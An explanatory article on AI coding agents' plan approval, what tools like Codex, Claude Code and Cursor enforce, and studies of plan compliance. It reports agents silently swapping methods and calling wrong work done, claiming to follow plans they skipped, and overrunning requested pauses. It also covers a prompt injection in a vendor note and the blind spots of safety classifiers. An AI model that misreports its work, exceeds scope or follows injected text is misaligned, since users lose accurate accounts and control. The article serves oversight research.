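# Approving an AI agent's plan and verifying what it delivers

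## Plans, methods and outcomes: what each check can see

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code editor, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web service. Many agents, especially coding agents, can write a plan and wait for the user to accept it before starting. Plan approval is the user's consent to that plan. It lets the user catch a misunderstanding early, when correcting it takes only a sentence or two. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work, and a step that looked easy may turn out to be impossible. The agent can then get a result some other way and still report that the task is done.

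### The loop between model and tools

The core of an agent is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model may respond by requesting a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model instead writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

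The model therefore chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one, and the plan is part of the text it works from. The plan can influence those choices, but nothing in the loop itself forces the next tool call to match it. Codex has a tool for rewriting the plan partway through a task, and in the definition that Bolin prints, the new plan is required but an explanation is optional. The turn ends when the model writes a message such as "I added the file you asked for", whether or not the file exists.

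### What the agent leaves behind

The *method* is the data, tools and steps the agent uses to get its result. The *outcome* is the state it leaves behind, which may be files, figures or changes in other systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference between the outcome and the agent's description of it. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

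That closing message is the *work report*, the agent's own account of what it did. The *action log* is the list of tool calls, recorded by the harness as they happen rather than written by the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of recorded coding sessions on this difference. The model writes both the plan and the report, so agreement between them is weak evidence of what the agent did. A reader can check both against the log.

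A *deviation* is any difference between the approved plan and what the agent did. A *fallback* is what the agent does when the planned method fails, including stopping to ask the user.

### Three invoices

Suppose a user at a company asks an agent to convert three invoices from dollars to euros, using a central bank's rate for the day of each invoice. The invoices are for 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 dollars, and the rates for the three days are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85 euros to the dollar. The agent proposes to fetch the rates from the bank's online service, multiply, and write the total into a file. The user approves the plan. The correct amounts are 9,000, 19,000 and 8,500 euros, for a total of 36,500 euros.

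The bank's service denies the agent access. The agent then applies an average rate of 0.90 to all three invoices, writes 36,000 euros into the file and reports that the task is done.

The average rate of 0.90 gives the wrong total, though it looks reasonable and is the plain mean of the three daily rates. The largest invoice fell on the day with the highest rate, so the average weighted by invoice size is 0.9125. Using 0.90 makes the second invoice 1,000 euros too low and the third 500 too high, which leaves the total 500 short. If the three invoices had been the same size, the total would have been right, but two of the three amounts would still have been wrong.

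Four people might look over this job, each with a different piece of it in front of them.

| Reader | What they have | What they notice | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the plan | A proposal to fetch the bank's daily rates | Nothing amiss; the method is sound | The refusal, the average rate, the wrong total |
| Tests only the total | 36,000 in the file, and a correct figure of 36,500 to compare it with | The total is 500 euros short | Why it is short |
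| Reads only the work report | A message that the task is done | Nothing amiss | The refusal, the average rate, the wrong total |
| Reads the action log | A refused request, then a calculation at 0.90 | The bank's rates never arrived, and one rate served for all three invoices | The size of the error, until they find the daily rates themselves |

The person who saw only the plan made no mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents and their limits, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in an argument (a value the agent passes to a tool). Here the faulty argument is the 0.90, which did not exist when the user approved the plan.

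The reader who tests the total does better, but only because the table gives the correct figure. Without it, they would have had to find the three daily rates themselves, which is most of the task. A looser test, such as checking that the file contains a plausible sum in euros, would not catch the incorrect total of 36,000.

Only the log shows the change of method, and even there a reader has to look at what the calls returned. A bare list of call names would show a request to the bank, a calculation and a written file, all in the planned order. Checking the returned results takes a minute in a job this small, but real logs run much longer. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user reading a chronological trace has to work out how each event relates to the task they delegated. The work report is far easier to read but much less complete. In the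 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, it referred to about one action in eleven.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers supervised agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, drafted plans together with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the work afterwards. Plan approval belongs with joint drafting. A user who approves a plan but doesn't monitor the run has to rely on the limits already in place and on any later review.

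### Harmless, disclosed and silent deviations

A *harmless deviation* is a departure from the plan that changes nothing the user had reason to care about. Suppose the bank also publishes its daily rates as a downloadable file, and the agent, unable to use the service named in the plan, takes the same three numbers from the file. Every figure is still correct.

There is some evidence that deviations of this sort are ordinary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the distance between an agent's plan and its actions did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. They conclude that "divergence was not deviance". That is probably right as far as it goes, though a substitution that nobody noticed would also leave the code uncorrected. Anthropic reached a similar view from the testing side. Its engineers found that tests which demand a fixed sequence of tool calls are too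 rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, so it is often better to grade what the agent produced. One of the company's models, Opus 4.5, failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better. (The airline might have marked it differently.)

The same guide also includes a case where the method itself matters. Its sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund went through and that the agent called the tool that verifies the customer's identity. An agent could issue the same refund without verifying identity. Whether deviating from a method is harmless therefore depends on why the user wanted it. An average exchange rate is good enough for a rough budget but not for accounts that must record each invoice at the rate on its date, and the agent may not know which the user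 needs.

The user can settle that if the agent tells them about the change. A *disclosed change* is one that the agent reports to the user, either before or after acting. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, sets the stricter rule. The assistant and the user agree on a scope of work, and if the assistant cannot finish the task within it, the assistant should notify the user and seek approval, even when going outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI's instructions for Codex with GPT-5.1, in a code change titled *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, cover smaller changes and require less. If the agent changes the plan, for example by making a small edit in place instead of writing the separate helper function it promised, it should mention this in its next update or in the closing recap.

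Telling the user afterwards is enough as long as the user can still do something about it. If an agent bases a total on an average rate and says so in its work report, this does the company little harm as long as someone reads the note before the figure goes into the books. If the agent has already sent the figure to the tax office, the note comes too late for the user to act on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes taking an irreversible step before asking as "notification rather than control".

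*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which certain events trigger a review before the agent gives its final response, so disclosure need not depend on what the agent thinks is worth mentioning. These events include material changes to the plan, which require someone to judge what is material, and failed tool calls, which require no judgement. In the invoice case, the bank's refusal alone would have triggered a review, after which the agent could have corrected the work, asked the user, or reported a result with its reservations.

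*Silent substitution* is a change of method that the agent does not disclose to the user. It does not require a false statement. For example, "I converted the three invoices; the total is 36,000 euros" does not mention the bank, but the user assumes the rates came from there because the approved plan said they would. Approval makes the omission more misleading in this case, because a user who had never seen a plan might have asked which rate the agent used.

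Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents from Reddit and sorted 6,623 reported failures into categories. Departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5% of them. One user complained of approving a plan, only for the agent to quietly do something else. People post about what annoys them, so the figure does not measure how often agents do this. False accounts of the work, which the researchers count separately, made up 10.3%. An agent can do both at once, as it would if it falsely reported that it had used the bank's daily rates. The researchers also showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users, who expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice.

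Developers have written rules against this kind of silence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It should not deliver a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. Such a rule describes intended behaviour, so a user with a finished file still has to check whether the agent followed it.

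### Why the plan sometimes has to change

Forbidding all deviations from the plan might prevent silent substitution, but when the bank's service refused a call, the agent would either stop or keep retrying. If it retried all night, it would follow the approved method and deliver nothing. Mittal and colleagues have a category for agents that stick to a plan after events have invalidated it. This category accounts for only 0.5% of the complaints, but a strict rule would presumably produce more of them.

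The problem starts with the timing of the plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent may have to inspect the resources it will use before it can tell which permissions its plan requires. The paper proposes approval in stages. The user first allows a limited exploration, the agent plans based on what it finds, and anything that needs wider access goes back to the user as a separate request. A trial call to the bank during the exploration would have exposed the refusal before the user approved the plan. Staged approval helps a good deal, but it cannot remove the problem, since a service that accepts a request in the morning may refuse it in the afternoon.

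The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that plans are resources for action and do not control it, and that much of the appearance of following a plan comes from how people describe their actions afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who take up the argument, note that coding agents typically write two sorts of plan. The first is an early task list that follows the wording of the user's request. The second, written after the agent has read the code, describes its next few steps in much finer detail. The two overlap only weakly. A user who approves a plan at the outset is likely to see something closer to the task list, written before the agent has learned most of what will shape the work.

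The user also cannot approve every step as it comes. OpenAI calls this impractical and warns that a stream of trivial requests could train people to confirm everything automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for long chains of actions. It recommends that humans decide at chosen points, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is.

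That leaves the agent, or the software around it, to decide which changes are big enough to bring back to the user. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that a new tool call needs no new approval while it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already made. But it may be unclear whether using an average rate is within the scope of "convert these invoices to euros". The record of scope that OpenAI sketches has fields for the permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost, constraints on tools and further details in free text. The agent could use the average rate and still comply with the first four. It would break the agreement only if someone had written down that it must use the bank's own rates for each day and may not replace them.

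If the method can change after approval, approval only tells the user what the agent intends to do and gives them a chance to object. Another check must establish whether the agent did it and whether the result is right, and there are three main candidates. An *acceptance test* checks the outcome to decide whether the user accepts the work, for example by recomputing the total from the daily rates. A *provenance record* links a result or a deviation to the actions and sources behind it. For the invoices, it would attach to each euro amount the rate used and the reply the agent took it from. A *contract* is a written statement, agreed before work starts, of the required results, the permitted methods and the permitted fallbacks. Here it might allow the agent to use the bank's published file if the service fails, and otherwise require it to stop and ask.

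Invoices are an easy case for all three checks because anyone with the right rates can work out the right total. Much of the work people now give to agents, especially research, has no such figure to compare with. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves.

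## Plan mode in coding tools: what approval changes

Plan mode is a setting in which a coding agent studies a project and writes a plan before it changes anything. Codex, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all have one. In each, the user switches it on with a key or a short command, then accepts the agent's plan or asks for changes.

The products differ in how they hold the agent to this arrangement. An *enforced permission* is a limit that the harness or the operating system applies to a tool call regardless of what the model chooses, so an attempted edit fails if edits are blocked. *Advisory text* is anything the model only reads, such as an instruction or a plan. It can influence the next tool call but cannot block it.

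### Exploring and writing the plan

Claude Code's software enforces most of the restrictions in plan mode. As Anthropic described it in November 2026, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan, while the software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves. Shell commands are harder to screen because they can delete files as well as list them. By default, a second model called the classifier, where available, reviews these commands and blocks those it rejects. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set. None of these safeguards, including the block on edits, applies in terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that removes nearly all prompts.

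Codex relies more on advisory text, with strict rules for plan mode written into the model's prompt. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 version of the instructions the model receives in plan mode, forbids "mutating" actions, such as editing files or applying patches. The model may still run tests and builds that write temporary files. If a user asks for the work itself while plan mode is on, the model should treat this as a request to plan the work.

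Codex's enforced limits are separate from its plan mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask the user. OpenAI advises people who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only mode with the /permissions command. *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists /permissions and /plan as separate commands, so a user who types only /plan shouldn't assume that this also makes the sandbox read-only. Cursor's *Plan Mode* covers the agent's questions, its research and the plan it produces, but not whether software blocks edits during planning.

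While exploring, the agent can discover the bank's refusal before the user approves the plan, but only if the tool lets it make a trial call. Claude Code's classifier allows read-only web requests by default, so it would probably allow this call. Codex turns network access off by default, so the agent would need the user's consent. If the agent never makes the call, it can write an equally convincing plan that relies on a service it cannot use.

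OpenAI's Codex prompt requires a plan to be "decision complete", meaning that whoever carries it out has no decisions left to make. The plan must name the files to change, the functions to add, the tests to run and the acceptance criteria. The agent should find facts about the project by inspecting it, and ask the user about preferences. If the user doesn't answer, the agent uses its recommended option and lists it in the plan as an assumption. A user who then approves the plan without reading the assumptions accepts the agent's choices without checking them.

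This detail is useful because it gives the user more to object to, but it takes longer to read and does not cover failures that nobody anticipated.

### What changes when the user approves

When the plan is ready, Claude Code lets the user choose whether to start in auto mode, start with manual approval of each edit, or keep planning. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Approving the plan ends plan mode and applies the chosen option's permissions to the session. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but pressing it while this prompt is open approves the plan. In Cursor, the user approves the plan by clicking Build, according to Cursor's *Plan mode* help page.

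In Claude Code, approval mainly loosens restrictions. It lets the agent start editing the source code, and in auto mode the agent can do so without asking. This change in permissions does not make the software compare later actions with the plan. The table shows the invoice job under three settings, assuming that the file is in the project folder and the user has added no rules of their own.

| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Code, asking before most actions | Codex, default settings |
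|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bank's daily rates, as planned | Classifier reviews the request | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Run a script that uses 0.90 for every invoice | Classifier reviews the command | Asks the user | Runs without asking |
| Write 36,000 into the file | Writes without asking | Asks the user | Writes without asking |
| Send the total to an outside service | Classifier reviews the request | Asks the user | Asks the user |

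In Codex, oddly, the agent needs consent to fetch the rates, which the user has already approved in the plan, but not to substitute the average rate. This is reasonable for a sandbox, which is meant to contain damage, because multiplying three numbers inside the project folder damages nothing outside it. But a user who is prompted about the bank but not about the average rate could easily conclude that the tool checks for departures from the plan.

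The automatic reviewers also look mainly for harm. Claude Code's classifier blocks force pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history), mass deletions in cloud storage and deployments to live systems, among other things. It also blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, but an easier way of doing the requested job may not look like such an action. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it leaves out tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. This would also hide the bank's refusal, so the classifier could see a request to the bank followed by a calculation, but not that the bank had supplied no rates.

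Codex has an optional automatic reviewer that examines only actions that already need approval, so it would never examine the calculation at 0.90. The reviewer's default policy checks for data leaks, probing for credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions.

Claude Code handles approval of a single dangerous action differently from approval of a plan. If the classifier blocks a force push, the user can clear the block in conversation, but must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague to clear the block. This approval normally covers one action, whereas hundreds of actions can follow one click on a plan, most of which the user has never seen described.

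### The plan in the model's context

When work begins on a plan, some tools let the user choose what else stays in the model's *context*, the text it works from. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation at the same time. Codex added a similar choice in version 0.122.0, according to release notes quoted in *Build the plan in a fresh context*, a Cursor user's feature request. The user wanted to plan with one model and build with a cheaper one, without carrying over the clutter of the discussion.

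Starting afresh makes the written plan more important. If the user mentioned during planning that the auditors insist on daily rates, but the plan includes only "convert the invoices", that requirement can be lost with the conversation. Long tasks carry a similar risk even without a deliberate fresh start. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* explains that Codex may compact a long context by summarising the relevant information and discarding what seems less relevant. The discarded details could include the user's reason for a step.

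Even when the whole plan stays in context, an agent may not follow its order. In *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, AndrewCurioso described three cases from two days of using Cursor, where "auto" means that Cursor picks the model and is unrelated to Claude Code's permission mode of the same name. In the first case, the plan required the agent to reproduce a bug on both the user's machine and the live system before fixing it, but the agent went straight to the fix. In the second, it was supposed to stop after a few steps while the user did some work by hand, but it carried on. In the third, the user had asked it to try a script by itself before updating an automated build system, to avoid wasting time on failed builds, but it updated the build system first.

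One user's account cannot show how common this is, and the user could not reproduce it reliably. The cases do show that when an agent skips reproducing a bug before fixing it, the user loses the evidence that it fixed the right bug. Testing the fix afterwards would not reveal the omission, because a correct fix looks the same whether or not the agent reproduced the bug first.

Someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff replied that models differ in how strictly they follow a plan's order and pauses. The agent carrying out the plan tries to finish every item in one pass, so "a 'wait' written inside the plan won't hold it". They suggested choosing a model the user trusts, or explicitly telling it to go step by step and stop at a certain point. These measures make the model more likely to comply, but the fix they called reliable was to split the plan at the manual step and send the rest as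 a later request. This works because the agent can't carry out instructions it hasn't received.

Researchers at DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, argued in a January 2026 post about Cline, another coding agent, that plans and rules files only add text to the context, and that agents can disregard them. In their experience, Cline would announce that it was building both halves of an application, build one, and claim to have followed its plan. They recommend a checklist in a separate file, where the agent must review, test and tick off each step before starting the next. That probably helps, and it gives the user something to inspect. But if the agent does the ticking, it could also tick a step it has skipped, so the checklist is enforced only if other software stops the agent from continuing without proof.

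In Claude Code's auto mode, a restriction that the user states in conversation is stronger than advice but weaker than an enforced rule. If the user tells the agent "wait until I review before deploying", the mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment, even where its default rules would allow it. The user has to lift the restriction in a later message; the agent cannot lift it by deciding that the review has taken place. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at each check, so it can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks a specified action in every permission mode.

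A deny rule suits a restriction on a specific command, such as a ban on deploying. "Use the bank's own rates" is much harder to express as a deny rule, because breaking it means doing an ordinary multiplication with the wrong rate.

### What approval is good for

Reviewing a plan is still worthwhile because it catches misunderstandings early. Cursor recommends planning for unclear requirements, changes that touch many files, and features that could be built in several sensible ways. It recommends skipping the plan for quick or familiar changes. When an agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor advises undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent through further messages. The company gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound because each correction after a misunderstanding has to work around code that should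 not exist.

Cursor's Revert button restores the user's files to an earlier point in the conversation, but it cannot recall an email or restore a customer's order deleted on another system. For such actions, reviewing the plan beforehand may be the user's only chance to prevent a mistake, provided the plan mentions the step.

The user can also add information that the agent can't find. Claude Code lets the user edit the proposed plan in a text editor, and Cursor presents the plan as an editable file. For example, someone in the accounts department may know that the bank rejects automated requests every quarter-end and that the published file has the same rates, and can add this in one line. The agent then starts with a better method and is less likely to need a substitute. The line is still advisory, like the rest of the plan, but a model that has read it is much better placed than one that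 must guess. Researchers have directly measured how often agents follow such plans.

### Approval fatigue and what reviewers miss

A user who wanted more control could decline auto mode and approve actions one at a time, but this can cause *approval fatigue*, the tendency to confirm everything automatically when requests keep coming. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox reduces approval fatigue by letting routine commands run inside fixed limits, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends auto mode for long tasks and for reducing "prompt fatigue". By late November 2026, Claude Code started in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

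Approving a plan is one way to ration attention, since it puts a single, larger decision at the start. But people may not decide well at an approval prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do with single actions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

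The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions. The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the original restriction and shows the exact pending action. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It takes these facts from recorded events, not the agent's own account, and leaves the judgment to the user.

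| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger, with the same facts linked together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

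Participants shown only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of linking the facts together is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each screen. The study was exploratory. It suggests that showing history helps, but the best way to show it is still unknown.

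Better screens also take time to review. At about 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take an hour and fifty minutes, and few people would be as careful on the last as on the first. Finding errors faster doesn't guarantee sound judgement either. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in which a display that helped people find errors in agent logs more quickly also gave them more false confidence.

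The experiment covered requests made in the middle of a task, when there was a history to show, whereas at plan approval there is almost none. A consequence statement could help later, just before the total is sent outside the company, by showing that the agent used one rate for all three invoices. But someone would have to make sending the total a checkpoint, and the software would have to detect that the choice of rate mattered.

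In the three products as their makers document them, approval can bind:

- The start of the work. In Claude Code, outside sessions with bypass permissions available, the software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves.
- The permissions that follow. The option the user picks in Claude Code determines whether later actions go to the user, to the classifier or straight through. Sandboxes and deny rules apply as well, but they come from the settings and would hold without a plan.

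Approval does not bind:

- The method. The agent can replace the bank's rates with an average if each action stays within its permissions.
- The order of steps, including any "wait for me" inside the plan. Sending the later steps as a separate request is a more dependable way to make the agent stop.
- Explanations and restrictions from the planning conversation, which the agent may lose when the tool clears or compacts the context. Claude Code's classifier enforces some restrictions, but only while it can still read them.
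- The result or the work report. Neither exists yet when the user approves.

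## Two experiments on whether agents carry out a given plan

An approved plan is mostly advisory text, so how closely an agent follows it depends largely on the model. Two research groups have measured this. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a standard plan for fixing bugs, then altered the plan to see what changed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans and compared runs in which the plan was only text with runs in which software enforced its structure.

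Both groups scored plan-following separately from success because either can occur without the other. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* that an agent can reach the user's goal by a roundabout path, or strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, a harness in which a model tries to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Its standing instructions contain a plan with four phases:

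- Navigate: read the relevant files and find the likely source of the bug.
- Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code.
- Validate: run that test again and write further tests of the fix.

They ran the harness with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small. Most of the 21,120 runs were attempts at 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bug reports from public projects. Each model worked under eight settings. One used the standard plan and another had no plan. Two left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added one (running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes). Another moved patching ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

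Software then labelled each action with the phase it belonged to. Running the project's existing tests counted as an extra phase, because the standard plan mentions only new tests. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

From the labels, Liu and colleagues calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

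- *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at least once.
- *Order* is the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the planned sequence. If some are out of place, the measure counts the longest set that is still in sequence. Returning to an earlier phase costs nothing.
- *Fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of phase in the run.

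The overall score, *plan compliance*, is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one short run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent reads files for three steps, edits the code in the fourth and submits a patch that does not fix the bug. The run includes only two of the plan's four phases, so coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. Those two are in the right sequence, but order is also 0.5 because the measure still divides by four. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 4/4 = 1. Compliance is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

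A skipped phase therefore lowers compliance twice, through coverage and through order. Other deviations reduce it much less. In another printed run, the agent went through all four phases but started writing a test before it had read the code, so it scored 0.75 for order and 0.91 for compliance. An agent that followed the whole plan and also ran the existing tests would score 0.93 for compliance, even though running those tests is good practice.

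### How closely four models followed the standard plan

Devstral-small followed the phases most consistently but also did things outside the plan, such as running existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added a phase but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

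The table gives average scores from the setting with reminders every five steps. The first figure in each cell is for bugs the agent fixed, and the second is for bugs it did not fix. Without reminders, DeepSeek-V3 scored lower and the other models scored about the same overall.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
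| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) complied more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar difference, but it was not significant. GPT-5 mini complied less on the bugs it fixed, probably because it took shortcuts on bugs it found easy, but this difference was not significant either.

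These links are weak evidence that following the plan causes success. Devstral-small's link is statistically significant, but its two scores in the table differ by only 0.01. DeepSeek-R1's gap is large, but runs that end early cover few phases and also fail to fix the bug, which would produce a gap even if the plan had no effect. Under some of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1's runs often ended early after it repeatedly wrote tool calls in the wrong format.

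Removing the plan is a better test, and all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they worked in much the same way without a plan. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, particularly DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. A plan can evidently help an agent that follows only part of it.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain in success to fewer detours, such as exploring unrelated folders. Most of these detours would not affect the compliance score, because reading an irrelevant file still counts as navigation.

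Liu and colleagues also ran the agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose solutions are less likely to be in the models' training data. Compliance fell by about 13% on average. The DeepSeek models in particular went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. The researchers kept only bugs that at least one of the models could fix under the standard plan. That left 31, so the 13% figure is better evidence that compliance fell than of how much it fell.

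### Plans as text and plans enforced by software

The phases in Liu and colleagues' plan are broad, and an agent would go through most of them anyway. Oota and colleagues studied plans with specific steps, such as "take mug from countertop", which the agents wrote for each task. They compared three conditions, using the same model and the same tools in each:

- No plan. The agent works in the ordinary loop of model and tools.
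- Plan as text. The model chooses a type of plan and writes one. The plan then goes into the prompt of the same ordinary loop, and nothing enforces it.
- Enforced structure. The model chooses a type of plan, and the harness passes the task to a program written for that type. The program determines what the model works on next.

There were four types of plan. A *predefined* plan is complete before work starts and does not change. In a *sequential* plan, the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers, each of which is another call to the model. In a *search* plan, the agent writes several competing plans and carries out each from a fresh start, and a judging model picks the most promising result.

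The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (both website tasks), and SWE-bench Verified. For plans given as text, a rule-based checker matched the steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the checker could score appeared in the planned order, but the agent could take any number of extra actions in between.

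| Tasks | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
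| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three collections as 22 to 45%, but Gemma-4 kept the planned structure in only 12.1% of its SWE-bench runs. WebArena is outside that summary and did better, at 42.2 to 67.9%. (Their discussion of WebArena gives a narrower range, 65.6 to 69.1%, which does not match their own table.)

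Agents kept longer plans intact less often in almost every case, partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that carries out each step in its place 80% of the time would keep a five-step plan intact 33% of the time and a ten-step plan only 11% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's decline on Mind2Web is about that size. Gemma-4's decline on ALFWorld is far steeper, from 49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8% for plans of six or seven, so something besides the rule must have contributed.

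The percentages are also rough, because it can be hard to tell whether a run followed its plan. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to move two pillows to a sofa one at a time. The agent found both on the same armchair and tried to pick them up together, but had to go back for the second. Two people who independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The checker agreed with each person to a similar degree, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

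### What enforcement did for success

Enforcing the plan's structure with software raised success, in some cases greatly. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed, with enforcement in the last three columns.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined plan | Type chosen by the model | Best single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
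| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| SWE-bench | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

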